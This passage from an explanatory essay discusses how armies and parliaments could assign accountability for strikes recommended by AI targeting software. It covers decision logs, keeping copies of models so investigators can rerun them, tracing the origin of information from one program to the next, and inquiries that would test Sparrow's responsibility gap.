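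| Alternatives | Whether the software also suggested "pipe", and whether a second drone or a later strike was possible |
| Time spent | That the captain took 30 seconds, after 11 hours on shift, and didn't open any other pictures |
| Reasons given | Why the captain thought the tube was a launcher and the expected harm acceptable |

The captain would have to give reasons in their own words before the strike, because a "target confirmed" button would reveal very little about their reasoning. Even at 20 seconds of dictation each, 600 decisions would take 3 hours and 20 minutes of a shift. To save time, an army could require full reasons only for approvals, or only for targets near civilians. If it doesn't have time even for those, the pace is probably too fast for proper checks as well.

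A log of inputs and outputs isn't enough to fully explain why the software chose a label. But if the army keeps an exact copy of the model, investigators can run it again on the same picture, then on a side view of the same object. If the label changes, the viewing angle may have contributed to the mistake. For an agent with a memory, investigators would need a copy of the memory too.

A log that covers only the captain could make the crumple zone worse. Investigators would have a second-by-second record of what the captain did, but no record of who demanded 600 decisions or who left the picture's age off the screen. Britain told the UN talks in 2018 that there should be "an auditable trail of the decision makers", with their assessments of whether a system suited the operation. Armies should keep that trail for advisory software as well as for weapons.

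Somebody also has to protect the log and be willing to read it. An independent body could hold a copy, so that the headquarters under investigation couldn't alter it. Bo and colleagues think it is a sensitive question whether outside investigators would get the same access as military investigators.

### Finding out whether AI was used

Investigators may not know whether software had a part in a strike, as Central Command's answers about Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's death showed. Suppose a vision model labels a building as an arms depot in March, and an analyst agrees and enters it in a database under the analyst's own name. In June, a planner picks the building from a list. The planner could honestly report that no AI was used in choosing the target. To avoid this, the record has to keep the origin of each piece of information as it passes from one program to the next.

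Autonomous weapons raise a similar problem, because a drone's wreckage may not show whether a pilot chose the target or the drone chose it after losing its signal. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) notes that public information doesn't always show how far people were involved in individual attacks.

Investigators also need to ask what each program did, because "AI was used" could mean that a program chose the target or only that it translated a report.

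### What would show that the gap is closed

No court is publicly known to have convicted anyone over a strike that AI recommended. It would help if a court ruled that officers act "wilfully" when they approve targets unchecked, knowing that many are wrong. Convicting a commander who had made proper checks impossible would be stronger evidence, because it would show that courts can hold someone responsible other than the last person to act. Even an acquittal could help if the court had the full log and could explain who had decided what, because Sparrow's condition is that somebody can answer for a death, which doesn't always require a prison sentence.

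Parliaments could close part of the accountability gap without a trial. Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify an oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon for certain attacks. The committee could privately question the people who reviewed the weapon, then publish a censored summary. They examined six oversight bodies, including those of Britain and the United States, and found that at most one could lawfully receive these notices today. A similar rule for targeting software would let a committee ask about the colonel's 600 decisions before anyone died.

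The best evidence would be a series of published inquiries, each based on complete logs. If 20 inquiries into wrongful strikes led to discipline for the final approver in 19 cases and for nobody else, the moral crumple zone would be hard to deny. If the inquiries instead found fault with commanders, buyers and developers as well, where the logs supported it, and governments compensated the victims' families, the responsibility gap would be largely closed in practice.

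The same inquiries could prove Sparrow right if they repeatedly found that civilians had died in attacks that should not have happened, although everyone from the developer to the captain had acted reasonably and nobody could explain the software's output. An army that kept getting that result would have a strong reason to stop using the system.
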